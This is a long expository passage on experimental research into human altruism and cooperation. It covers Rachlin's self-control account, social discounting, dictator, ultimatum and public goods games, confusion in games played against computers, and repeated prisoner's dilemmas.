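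Rachlin attributes the reversal to what the students had learned outside the laboratory. Tit-for-tat rewards and punishes the player, while Pavlov behaves as though the player were rewarding and punishing it. People usually respond to rewards and punishments from others, and machines usually do not, so students cooperated when their opponent behaved as their experience had led them to expect. The economist Daniel Zizzo replied that this was only conjecture, and that people care about fairness towards other people but not towards computers. Fairness alone does not explain why students cooperated less with tit-for-tat when they thought it was a person, so the reversal suggests that expectations played a part. The reversal is weaker evidence about which expectations mattered, because the groups also saw different things on their screens and Baker and Rachlin did not measure the students' past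 experience.

### Why a pattern should be rewarding when its parts are not

Rachlin concedes that the case for treating altruism as self-control may not be empirical. It rests on two assumptions that his critics disputed: that habitual altruism leads to a happier life than habitual selfishness, and that each altruistic act is less pleasant than the selfish alternative.

Ainslie and Haslam object that Rachlin never explains why an altruistic life should be rewarding if the acts that make it up are not. They think that people find other people's experiences rewarding in themselves. We can call up pleasant feelings at will, but we soon tire of them, as we do of daydreams. Events in other people's lives hold our interest better because they are surprising and outside our control. Sympathy can be a temptation, and people sometimes avoid feeling it for someone who may soon ask them for help that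 demands a lot of them. On this view, the woman at the fire may be acting on impulse, against her duty to her own family, because she cannot bear to imagine the child burning. They add that if altruism depended on learned foresight, young children would show none.

The economist Herbert Gintis also denied that altruism requires self-control. In his view, people help because they feel immediate pity, or would feel ashamed or guilty if they did nothing. He cited experiments in which players who paid to punish freeloaders said they were angry. Rachlin replied that anger does not explain why they paid to punish rather than banging on the table. He also cited studies of avoidance in which the act usually came before the unpleasant emotion, so relief from the emotion could not have reinforced it. This reply is less convincing for the woman at the fire, who may well be horrified before she moves.

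Rachlin objected to the idea that another person's reward can reinforce one's own behaviour. He argued that a man who puts a dollar into a drinks machine will soon stop if a stranger takes the can. The man probably will stop, but a father will keep putting in dollars for his thirsty daughter. The example shows only that a stranger's drink is a weak reward for this man, so it doesn't rule out that benefits to other people can be rewards.

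Rachlin argues that we find out what is rewarding by offering choices. A hungry rat prefers doing nothing to pressing a lever if those are the only options, but it prefers pressing the lever and eating to doing neither. The rat therefore values a whole that contains a part it would rather avoid. Similarly, Rachlin says that most of us would choose a heroic life over a timid one if offered each as a whole, and that asking why heroism is valuable is then like asking why food is valuable.

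In the rat's case, though, we know which part of the pattern is attractive, because the rat will choose food when no lever is involved. The heroic life is supposed to be attractive even though none of the acts in it is. Rachlin's fondness for crossword puzzles is a closer parallel, since he doesn't enjoy writing in the last letter for its own sake but wouldn't want to leave the puzzle unfinished. Stephen Kaplan and Raymond De Young suggested that people enjoy puzzles because they have evolved to enjoy solving problems, and would choose to be heroes because they want the respect of others. Rachlin answered that learning and evolution are compatible, since people differ genetically in their ability to learn calculus but still have to learn it. This is a fair reply about evolution, but heroes may still value respect and not the pattern.

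Rachlin also argued by elimination. Suppose a soldier learned at school and in church to do his duty, and now advances under fire. He can tell a battlefield from a classroom, and he knows that no amount of praise is worth dying for. Rachlin infers that since praise cannot be sustaining his behaviour, the pattern of behaviour must sustain itself. But the soldier might want to protect his friends, and Piccinini and Schulz's account of learned desires allows that an upbringing that relied on praise could have given him that desire. Edmund Fantino and Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino thought that ordinary behaviourist principles could explain such behaviour, because people generalise from acts that others have rewarded and avoid the regret of failing to help.

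### Whether some suitable pattern can always be found

Rachlin's definition does not specify which longer activity to compare an act with. He believed it would always be possible to find one that makes an altruistic act self-controlled as well. If so, no altruistic act could count against his theory. The same difficulty arose for utility theory when a defender could redescribe outcomes without limit.

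The philosopher Patrick Grim pointed out that when he butters burnt toast in the pantry at midnight, he is scraping, buttering, fumbling in the dark and indulging himself, all at once. A theory of reinforcement has to explain which of these behaviours the toast reinforces. Rachlin agreed that an act can belong to several patterns, as a note can belong to several melodies, but let observers choose the pattern that suited their purposes. In the lecture game, he could explain either choice afterwards by saying that people who chose Y were continuing a lifelong pattern and that people who chose X saw the game as separate from real life, but he could not have predicted which they would choose.

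J. McKenzie Alexander, another philosopher, raised two problems with the definition. The first was that if a father reluctantly stays an extra hour at work, the act is altruistic if the group in the third condition is his company, but not if it is his family. Rachlin accepted this, because he regarded altruism as a judgement that a community makes for its own purposes. Alexander also asked how a behaviourist could know that the woman at the fire prefers to stay outside, given that she went in. Rachlin replied that separate tests can measure preferences for parts and for wholes, as they do with the rat. Such tests work in a laboratory, but nobody has tested the woman's preferences between whole lives.

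The philosopher Hugh Lacey doubted that anyone could identify the relevant patterns in ordinary life without using words such as "love" and "justice", which already refer to what people value and intend. Rachlin thought that love is itself a pattern of behaviour. In his view, a man who has abused his family all his life and says on his deathbed that he loves them is wrong, whatever he is feeling. Rachlin felt no more obliged to specify the patterns than a physicist is to predict the path of a falling leaf. But a physicist can identify the forces on the leaf without seeing where it lands, whereas Rachlin often inferred the pattern from the act he wanted to explain.

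A researcher could avoid this by identifying the pattern first. She could record whether people vote, give to charity and pick up litter, and then test whether those who do are more likely to choose Y. Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo were pessimistic about such predictions, because differences in personality predict single acts poorly. They also cited a finding that most players defect once they learn their partner's choice, even if the partner cooperated, but that more cooperate when they do not know it. A firm habit of cooperation should not depend on knowing the partner's choice. Zizzo reported more encouraging results from experiments then in progress. People who had first played games that favoured cooperation cooperated more in new games with different partners. This supports the idea that people learn something broader than a single response, at least for the length of an experiment.

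### Social distance and delay

In 2002, Randolph Grace, Anthony McLean and Orn Bragason suggested that altruism might be explained without patterns of behaviour. If another person's reward loses value for us with social distance, just as a reward loses value with delay, then an altruist is someone for whom that value falls slowly. She could help strangers because, in each case, that is what she most wants to do.

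Researchers now call this decline social discounting. In *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*, researchers measured it through indifference points, as they did for delay, but offered people choices such as $100 for themselves or $200 for a sibling, an acquaintance or a stranger. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* reports that across many cultures the results fit a hyperbola,

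*v* = *V*₀/(1 + *kN*),

where *v* is the amount a person will give up for somebody at social distance *N*, *V*₀ is the undiscounted value and *k* measures how steeply she discounts. *N* is 1 for someone as close as a spouse or child and 100 for a stranger. If *V*₀ is $90 and *k* is 0.05, she will give up about $86 for her husband, $45 for somebody at distance 20 and $15 for a stranger. People known for extraordinary acts of altruism valued the welfare of distant others more highly than comparison participants did.

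The formula has the same shape as the one for delay. Rachlin and Bryan Jones later argued that the delay curve shows how far a person's self extends into the future, and that the other curve shows how far it extends towards other people. But one formula can describe two unrelated processes. As Elias Khalil remarked in 2002 about Rachlin's original analogy, a bat's forelimbs are not the same as a bird's wings just because both animals fly.

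Experiments that combine the two kinds of discounting are more informative. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* describes a finding by Richard Yi and colleagues that people become more generous when their own reward and the other person's are delayed by the same amount. Suppose a woman can take €50 herself or let a friend have €100, which she values at €40. She takes the €50. Now suppose both payments are a year away, and the delay halves the value of her own reward to her but reduces the value of her friend's by only a quarter. The two are then worth €25 and €30 to her, so she lets her friend have the €100. The paper reports that the effect was larger when the other person was socially distant.

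This fits Rachlin's view that selfishness resembles giving in to an immediate temptation. But it also fits the simpler explanation that people discount their own rewards more steeply than other people's, which does not require them to value a pattern of behaviour.

### Pain and the risk of death

The woman at the fire is trying to prevent harm, and social discounting seems to work differently for harm than for money. *Social discounting of pain* cites several experiments in which people accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again. Participants would even pay more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. If another person's pain matters less to us than our own, we should prefer that they suffer instead of us. For example, if a shock is worth −10 to a participant when she receives it and −2 when a stranger does, she should let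 the stranger have it. The participants who did otherwise may have cared about the other person or dreaded feeling responsible. Either way, we cannot predict from what someone gives a stranger in a money task what she would do to keep the stranger from being hurt.

Death raises a further problem for Rachlin's theory, because the woman no longer benefits from her pattern of altruism if she dies. If she stays outside, she will certainly live, but she will have broken the pattern. If she has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the fire, and any value she places on the child's life is ignored, going in is better for her only if breaking the pattern would take away more than 10 per cent of the value of the rest of her life. The economist David Levine suggested a harder case, in which a woman throws herself on a grenade to protect her fellow soldiers. If she has a 95 per cent chance of dying, breaking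 the pattern would have to take away more than 95 per cent of that value.

One failure to act altruistically might ruin the whole pattern for some people, as the missing ending ruined the symphony for Rachlin. But Grace and his co-authors pointed out that it need not, since someone who acts altruistically 99 per cent of the time is still an altruist. Levine also asked why people do not learn the more useful habit of being altruistic except when it is likely to kill them. Rachlin answered that people who make exceptions case by case lose the benefits of the pattern, and that few people on their deathbeds regret having been too altruistic. The first part of this answer is convincing for alcohol, because a drinker can find a new excuse every evening, but much less so for grenades, because a soldier could make an exception for them and still be generous every day of her life.

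No laboratory task has measured how much a person would lose by breaking such a pattern. Players in Rachlin's experiments risked a few points or an imaginary $200, and he acknowledged that a thirty-minute experiment could never reproduce rewards that build up over months and years. His experiments show that people cooperate more when the experimenter groups their choices or changes what they believe about their partner. To explain why a woman enters a burning building, we would also have to know what she had done in earlier emergencies, whether she had time to think, and whether she would have gone in if somebody else was about to rescue the child.

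## Experiments in which cooperation costs money and brings no return

Economists can control the conditions of a ten-dollar gift much better than those of a rescue from a fire. They can keep the giver and recipient from meeting or learning each other's names, and they can rule out any later chance to return the favour. A person who understands these conditions and still gives is not maximising her earnings. In this section, "reward" means money, unless a theory includes other people's earnings in a player's utility.

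### Three games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, say $10, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Someone who wants only money gives nothing. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that players gave 28 per cent on average. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

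In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum such as €10, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. In industrial societies, people usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders refuse about half of all offers below 20 per cent. People may offer that much because they are fair or because they fear a refusal. They give less in the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, so fear probably explains part of the offer. Fear of losing money cannot explain the refusals, because a responder who turns down €2 from a stranger loses €2 and gains nothing later.

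Responders take the cost of refusing into account. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the amount at stake in Indian villages from 20 rupees to 20,000. At the highest stakes, hardly anyone refused even a low offer.

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) describes a typical version, run in Lausanne. Four players get 20 units each and choose how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players. Each unit a player contributes returns 0.4 to her, so she loses 0.6, while each of the other three gains 0.4.

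| | Her earnings | Earnings of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody gives anything** | 20 | 20 |
| **Everyone gives everything** | 32 | 32 |
| **Only she gives nothing** | 44 | 24 |
| **Only she gives, and gives everything** | 8 | 28 |

A player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Players still tend to contribute about half of their units in the first round, then less as the game goes on.

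### The same games in fifteen small-scale societies

Most of the players in these experiments were students, but from the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who have strict rules for dividing a catch, offered 58 per cent. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often offered more than half and responders often refused, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

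In all fifteen societies, people's behaviour differed from that of purely selfish players. Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more at markets and depended more on working with others outside the family. Within a society, a person's age, sex or wealth predicted very little about how they behaved.

Some players recognised the games from their own lives. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) quotes the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game with the Orma, herders in Kenya. Her assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for schools and other projects. Ensminger suggested that the Orma gave generously because they associated the game with this custom. Villagers who don't contribute to a real harambee face sanctions, but players faced none in the game.

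These differences make it unlikely that people everywhere are born with the same fixed concern for strangers. They do not show whether an Orma player gave because she wanted her neighbours to have the money or because people in her village always give.

### Paying to punish

In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let laboratory players punish people who contributed nothing, as real villagers can. The players were 240 students in a public goods game with the payoffs above. After each round, players saw what the others in their group had given and could pay to reduce another member's earnings. Each unit a player spent took three units from the person punished. The groups changed every round and no two players met twice, so if punishment made a free rider more cooperative, only other players benefited.

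Under these rules, 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, although a player who wants only money would never do so. Most of the punishment came from people who had given more than average and fell on people who had given less. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent of players contributed everything, while 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

Self-interest explains the high contributions more easily than the punishment. A player who keeps all 20 units earns 12 more than if she gave them, so a selfish player will contribute if she expects to lose more than 12 units in punishment for keeping them. A minority of willing punishers can therefore make a selfish majority cooperate. Binmore describes a model by Jakub Steiner in which players need to be only slightly angry to punish. They punish only the worst free rider and split the cost, so each pays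 very little, but every player still has a reason to avoid being the worst.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported the results of the game in sixteen cities. In some of them, including Muscat and Athens, players often punished people who had given more than the punishers themselves. The punishers may have been taking revenge for earlier punishment or resenting people who made them look stingy. Either motive can lead people to give up money without concern for the group.

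### Disliking inequality

In 1999 Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones who have less. A player's utility in their model is

*U* = own earnings − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead),

where α is at least as large as β. With more than two players, the model averages these gaps over the others. A selfish player has an α and a β of zero.

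In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by cooperating too. If she defects, she earns 6, which is 5 more than her partner, so her utility is 6 − 5β. She will therefore cooperate with a cooperator if β is at least 0.2. If her partner defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 − 5α by cooperating, so she defects. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, however much both players dislike inequality.

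Her choice then depends on what she expects her partner to do. If α and β are both 0.6, she will cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that her partner will. By contrast, a player who simply values each of her partner's points at more than a quarter of one of her own cooperates whatever she expects. Fehr and Schmidt's model can thus explain conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do and stop when others stop.

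The model can also explain refusals and punishment. If David's α is 0.5, he will refuse any offer below €2.50, because being behind Clara bothers him more than the money pleases him. In a two-player game, spending one unit to take three from someone who is ahead is worthwhile if α is above 0.5, because it narrows the gap by two units.

The inequality-aversion model explains dictators' choices less well. Giving away a dollar narrows a dictator's lead by two dollars, so she should give half if β, the weight she puts on her dislike of being ahead, is above one half, and nothing if it is below. But about four in ten of Engel's dictators gave a share other than nothing, half or everything. The model could allow for gifts between nothing and half if the dislike grew faster than the gap.

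Binmore reports a more serious criticism by Avner Shaked. Fehr and Schmidt said they had estimated their parameters from ultimatum games and then used them to predict behaviour in other games. But a person who offers half in an ultimatum game could have any β between 0.5 and 1, and Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 because it "seemed more plausible". In the public goods game above, if the others give everything, a player who keeps one unit gains 0.6 and moves one unit ahead of everyone else, so she will give everything only if β is at least 0.6. A β of 0.55 would fit the ultimatum offers equally well but predict that she gives nothing.

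People also care about why an outcome is unequal. In 2003 Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave proposers a choice between two ways of dividing ten points. When the proposer could have split the points equally but offered two, 44 per cent of responders refused. When the only alternative was to offer nothing, 9 per cent refused the same two points. A utility function that depends only on the two players' earnings cannot explain this difference.

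If we treat utility as the reward, trial-and-error learning can produce the behaviour that social preferences imply. Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, simulated learners whose rewards combined their own earnings with social motives, in a game where groups voted on whether to fine people who gave less than everything. The learners behaved similarly to human players in an earlier experiment. Some uncooperative people in that experiment were willing to lose money as long as they earned more than the rest of their group.

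### Norms from outside the laboratory

Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few will make large ones. He thinks that economists who claim more than this mistake unfamiliarity with a game for a preference. Just over half of players cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the game reminds them of everyday dealings in which they meet the same people repeatedly and others punish cheating, so they follow the norm that works there. As they gain experience with new partners, they learn that this norm does not work in the laboratory.

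Binmore has to explain why people keep refusing low offers in ultimatum games even after about ten rounds. He answers that every possible split is a Nash equilibrium. If responders refuse anything below 40 per cent, a proposer does best to offer exactly 40 per cent, and a responder who gets that offer does best to accept it. A group that arrives with this norm therefore learns almost nothing that would change it.

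Binmore also re-examined an experiment by Fehr and colleagues in which employers offered wages and workers then chose how hard to work. Workers worked harder for generous wages, which Fehr and colleagues attributed to reciprocity. Binmore points out that in 16 of the 26 final rounds in which a worker could have reciprocated, the worker made the least effort possible. Many workers had apparently worked harder in earlier rounds to protect their future wages. In the other ten final rounds, the worker reciprocated even though there were no future wages to protect.

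He concludes that it is not useful to model inexperienced players as maximising anything, and says he knows of no case in which a utility function fitted to their play in one game predicted their play in another. Andreoni and Miller's students are a partial counterexample, because their mostly consistent choices roughly predicted how often other people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Giving to computers

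The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West suspect that many players don't understand the game. The selfish choice in a public goods game is to give nothing, so a selfish player who makes a mistake gives something and looks generous. When experimenters raised the return enough to make giving everything the selfish choice, people gave more but still kept some back.

To measure how much cooperation comes from confusion, researchers replace the other players with computers, which cannot benefit from kindness. Houser and Kurzban (2002) did this in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion. They acknowledged that a player might still contribute in order to save the experimenter money.

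In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types of player among people playing with computers as other researchers had found among people playing with each other. ZME Science quotes the paper as reporting that 50 per cent of the 72 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the computers gave more, and 21 per cent gave nothing. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew says that many of the conditional cooperators appear to think that generosity will make them money. That belief would be correct for a project that fails unless enough people join in, and this may be the kind of project they know best.

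Comparing how people treat human and computer partners is more informative when the same people play with both. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes an experiment in which 845 participants stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, once with human partners and once with computers that chose at random. On average, participants gave people 34 per cent of their units and computers 30 per cent. Only 7 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing.

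The paper allows that participants may have treated computers like people out of a deep-seated habit of cooperating, but argues that the same habit could equally misfire with anonymous strangers. This is a good reason not to take every gift to a stranger as evidence of concern for them. It does not show that concern is absent, because someone who thanks a ticket machine out of habit may still be grateful when thanking a person.

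Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested in several ways whether people understood the game. The 616 players, most of them students, played one round with computers, then nine with people, then another with computers. In the first round, 82 per cent gave something to the computers, and the average gift was 8.2 units. The researchers later asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take account of what the others give. Only 25 per cent chose the correct answer, which is no.

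The experimenters also varied what players learned after each round with other people. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent of players' units when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent when they saw only what the others had given. The faster fall among players who saw their earnings suggests that they were learning how the game worked, because disappointed conditional cooperators, who give if others give, should have reacted mainly to the others' behaviour. Burton-Chellew and West reached the same conclusion from 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

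These results do not support Binmore's stronger claim, for which he cites two surveys, that 90 per cent of players end up contributing nothing. If that had been true in Lausanne, the average contribution could not have been above 10 per cent. However, the Lausanne groups stayed together, which gave players some reason to keep cooperating.

The mistakes also cost little, since each unit was worth 0.025 Swiss francs and the average gift to the computers came to about twelve centimes. People may not think hard about twelve centimes, so we cannot infer from these errors that they would misunderstand a decision about a month's wages.

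Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants about their motives when playing with human partners. Fifty-four per cent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 per cent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent said they had put the group's earnings before their own.

### Training players and telling them the answer

If confusion causes the giving, explaining the game should stop it. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 participants that they would earn most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, and explained why. These participants still gave 8.0 of their 20 units on average, compared with 9.2 for participants who were not told this. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect even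 a reduction of a third. The amount given is more informative than the difference, because these participants gave away two fifths of their units after reading that doing so would lose them money.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained their participants more thoroughly. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and fell into different types depending on which they played with. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences largely explain the gifts to people, and suggested that social norms explain the remaining gifts to computers.

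Critics of Wang and colleagues doubt that the training worked. In the second of the two experiments, only 4 per cent of participants failed a question about the most profitable contribution when the others gave a stated amount. But 74 per cent wrongly answered the 2016 question about whether the best contribution depends on what others give, as Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. Some may have thought that their own contribution would influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that there was no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell how much the training helped. Wang, Li and colleagues reply, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, that experimenters should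 minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Asking players whether they understand the game is not enough to establish that they do. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that only 2.8 per cent of participants in its first study said they had not fully understood the task. In Lausanne, only 3 per cent said they did not know the answer to the question about earnings, but 72 per cent got it wrong. The main finding of the experiments on one-time decisions was that people did not give more when each contribution produced more for the group. This is also a problem for theories of social preferences, which predict that people who dislike inequality or care about the group's total will give more in that case.

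Other experiments suggest that players differ. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, separated several causes of conditional cooperation. They attributed at least 40 per cent of it to residual factors, which may include confusion. Most of the rest came from a dislike of inequality, and very little from reciprocity. When other experimenters varied the financial incentives, about a quarter of players matched the others' contributions only if matching made the group better off. A player who misunderstood the payoffs would probably not follow such a precise rule.

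Confusion therefore explains much of the giving in public goods games, but not all of it. It is a poor explanation of giving in the dictator game, where anyone can see that each dollar they give away reduces their own earnings by a dollar.

### Rand's theory of habit

The psychologist David Rand developed an idea close to Binmore's into a theory of decision-making called the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits us in daily life, because we meet the same people again and they talk about us, so we acquire a habit of cooperating. We apply this habit without thinking, even in a one-off game. If we have time to think, some of us notice that the game is different and keep the money. On this theory, the traveller tips in a strange town because tipping benefits her at the café near her home. Delton and colleagues explained one-off generosity in a similar way, but attributed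 it to natural selection instead of habit.

If the theory is right, people should be more generous when they have to hurry. In 2012 Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak made some players of a public goods game decide within ten seconds and others wait at least ten seconds. The hurried players gave more. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies that had encouraged either intuition or deliberation. Intuition increased cooperation by 17 per cent when cooperating could not benefit the player, and had no significant effect when it could.

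Many players in the original experiments had missed the ten-second limit, however, and the analysis had excluded them. Excluding them can make time pressure appear to increase generosity when it has no effect. Suppose generous people tend to decide quickly and selfish people slowly, whatever the instructions. Dropping the slow players from the hurried group would then leave mostly generous people in it.

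In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published 21 coordinated replications of an experiment on whether time pressure changes how much people give. Two thirds of the players told to decide quickly missed the time limit. Among players who followed the timing rules, those told to decide quickly gave about 10 percentage points more than the others. When the analysis included everyone, they gave 0.4 points less. The 10-point difference therefore seems to result from leaving out players who broke the timing rules, not from time pressure.

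In 2018 Ozan Isler and colleagues used a procedure that persuaded more players to keep to the time limit, and did find more cooperation under time pressure. But a 2020 analysis of 82 experiments by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found an overall effect that was not distinguishable from zero once they excluded six experiments that told players to rely on emotion. Goeschl and Lohse (2018) also ask, in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, whether players in these experiments calculate their contributions or are confused. A player with ten seconds to read and decide may give more simply because she has not worked out the payoffs.

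These failures count against the claim that quick decisions are more cooperative, but a habit of cooperating could carry over into one-off games however quickly people decide. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tested for this carry-over more directly in 2016. Some participants first played prisoner's dilemmas that usually lasted many rounds, in which cooperating paid, and others played short ones, in which it did not. In the anonymous one-off games that followed, participants from the long games were more generous. This supports the learning claim, because the experimenters varied whether cooperation had paid earlier but kept the stakes of the later games the same for everyone. The experiment covers only habits acquired within about an hour, and it does not show what the participants wanted when they gave.

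### Paying to avoid the decision

Players in dictator games understand what they are doing, but whether they give depends on what other options they have. In 2007 John List compared a standard dictator game with one in which players could also take money from the other person. About 70 per cent gave something in the standard game, but only 10 per cent gave anything when they could take up to $5. If the givers had only wanted the other person to have more money, the option to take some should not have changed their choice. Many of them may have given to avoid choosing the most selfish option available.

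In a 2006 study, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes had players in a dictator game decide how to divide $10 between themselves and another person. Each player could then leave with $9 instead, and the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third of players left. Somebody who wanted only money would have kept the $10, and somebody who cared about the other person would have given them at least the dollar that leaving cost. In another version, the other person would not find out about the game whatever the player did, and hardly anyone paid to leave. The players who left in the first version seem to have minded what the other person would think of them.

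This experiment identifies a motive because it lets players avoid the other person's disappointment without helping. Most money games do not offer that option. They can show that a player who understands the rules wants something besides her own earnings, and they can measure how much she will pay for it. But when a player in a dictator game gives $3, the same $3 benefits the stranger and gives her a clear conscience, so the size of her gift does not show which of the two she wanted.

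## Experiments on repeated games and learning

In most of the money games described so far, players had nothing to gain by cooperating. If people maximise their own earnings over time, they should cooperate more when they are likely to meet the same partner again. In this section, "reward" means points or money, except in models that add a separate reward for cooperating.

### The chance of another round

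Experimenters cannot make people play a prisoner's dilemma forever, so after each round a computer decides at random whether the same two players will play another. The players know the probability of another round. For a player who simply adds up her points, this probability is the δ in the earlier calculations.

In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used this method with programmed opponents. As they raised the chance of another round from about one in ten to nine in ten, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their participants played just one game at each probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 later papers covering 2,415 participants, who played at least seven games each. They used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. The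 same increase in the chance of another round would raise cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points, from 20 to 81 per cent, by the fifteenth.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found more cooperation in games that ended after a random number of rounds than in games with a fixed length equal to the random games' average. When players know which round is the last, cooperation often starts high but falls almost to zero in that round.

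### How well the threshold predicts cooperation

In the largest of their own early experiments, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 games each, randomly re-paired for every game. Each player got 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. The payoff to each player for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, making the threshold for δ 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 respectively.

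The third column of the table shows the minimum probability a selfish player must assign to her partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for cooperating to be worthwhile. The last two columns show how many students cooperated in the first round.

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Belief needed | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
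| **1/2** | 32 | never worthwhile | 34% | 10% |
| **1/2** | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| **1/2** | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| **3/4** | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| **3/4** | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| **3/4** | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Only the first row is below the threshold. In that row, cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to between 5 and 6 per cent in late ones, so most students who started out cooperating learned to stop. Being above the threshold did not guarantee cooperation, since most students in the second and fourth rows also defected.

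How confident a player must be that her partner will cooperate explains much of the difference. With the payoffs used throughout (5 each, 2 each, or 6 and 1) and an even chance of another round, a player who meets a grim-trigger partner earns 10 points on average by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If her partner always defects, she earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Cooperating therefore gains her 2 points or loses her 1, so she should cooperate if she thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above one third. When the chance of another round, δ, is 7/8, the gain rises to 20 points and the loss is still 1, so the chance of a cooperative partner need only be above one in 21. In an experiment with payoffs in these proportions and that δ, 86 per cent of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game.

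Even this refinement leaves much unexplained. In the 2011 experiment, there were nine sessions where a 50 per cent belief that the other player would cooperate was more than enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In three of them, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first. Cooperation can decline in a group that happens to begin with many defectors, because each defection makes another player more pessimistic.

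### What players learn from one game to the next

The pooled data contain direct evidence for the learning claim. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were probably now playing someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to open by cooperating after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five. Chance alone determined how long each game lasted, so players who had long games were not more cooperative to begin with.

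A perfectly informed maximiser would ignore the length of her last game, since the length of the next is independent of it. Many players seem to have known the odds. When Dal Bó asked how many rounds to expect, 71 per cent gave the exact average for a δ of 1/2, and 56 per cent did for a δ of 3/4. Either the players who didn't give the exact average were still learning the odds, or players who knew the odds were still influenced by having profited from a long partnership.

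People did not learn the way the simulated learners did. Win-stay, lose-shift was the only strategy that reliably kept Barfuss and Meylahn's learners cooperating, but it is rare among human players. In 15 of 17 treatments, most players' behaviour matched always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. People use tit-for-tat after only a few dozen games, so they presumably bring the idea of reciprocating with them to the laboratory.

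### Whether repeated cooperation is selfish

Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude in their survey that most cooperation in these games is strategic, meaning that people cooperate so that their partner will cooperate later. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012), who let players make one choice in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated more when the game might continue. Few cooperated in a last round, even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

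Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anna Dreber and colleagues found in 2014 that players who gave more in a dictator game were no more likely to cooperate in repeated games where cooperation could pay. But selfish and generous players have the same reason to cooperate in those games, so we would not expect generosity to make much difference. In games where cooperation could not pay, the more generous players did cooperate more. Most participants said that they were mainly trying to earn the most points in the long run.

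If cooperation is a kind of prudence, patient people should cooperate more. One study tested for this correlation and found none. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because a laboratory game lasts minutes, and someone too impatient to save for retirement may still be able to wait for the next round.

### Repeating whatever was good enough

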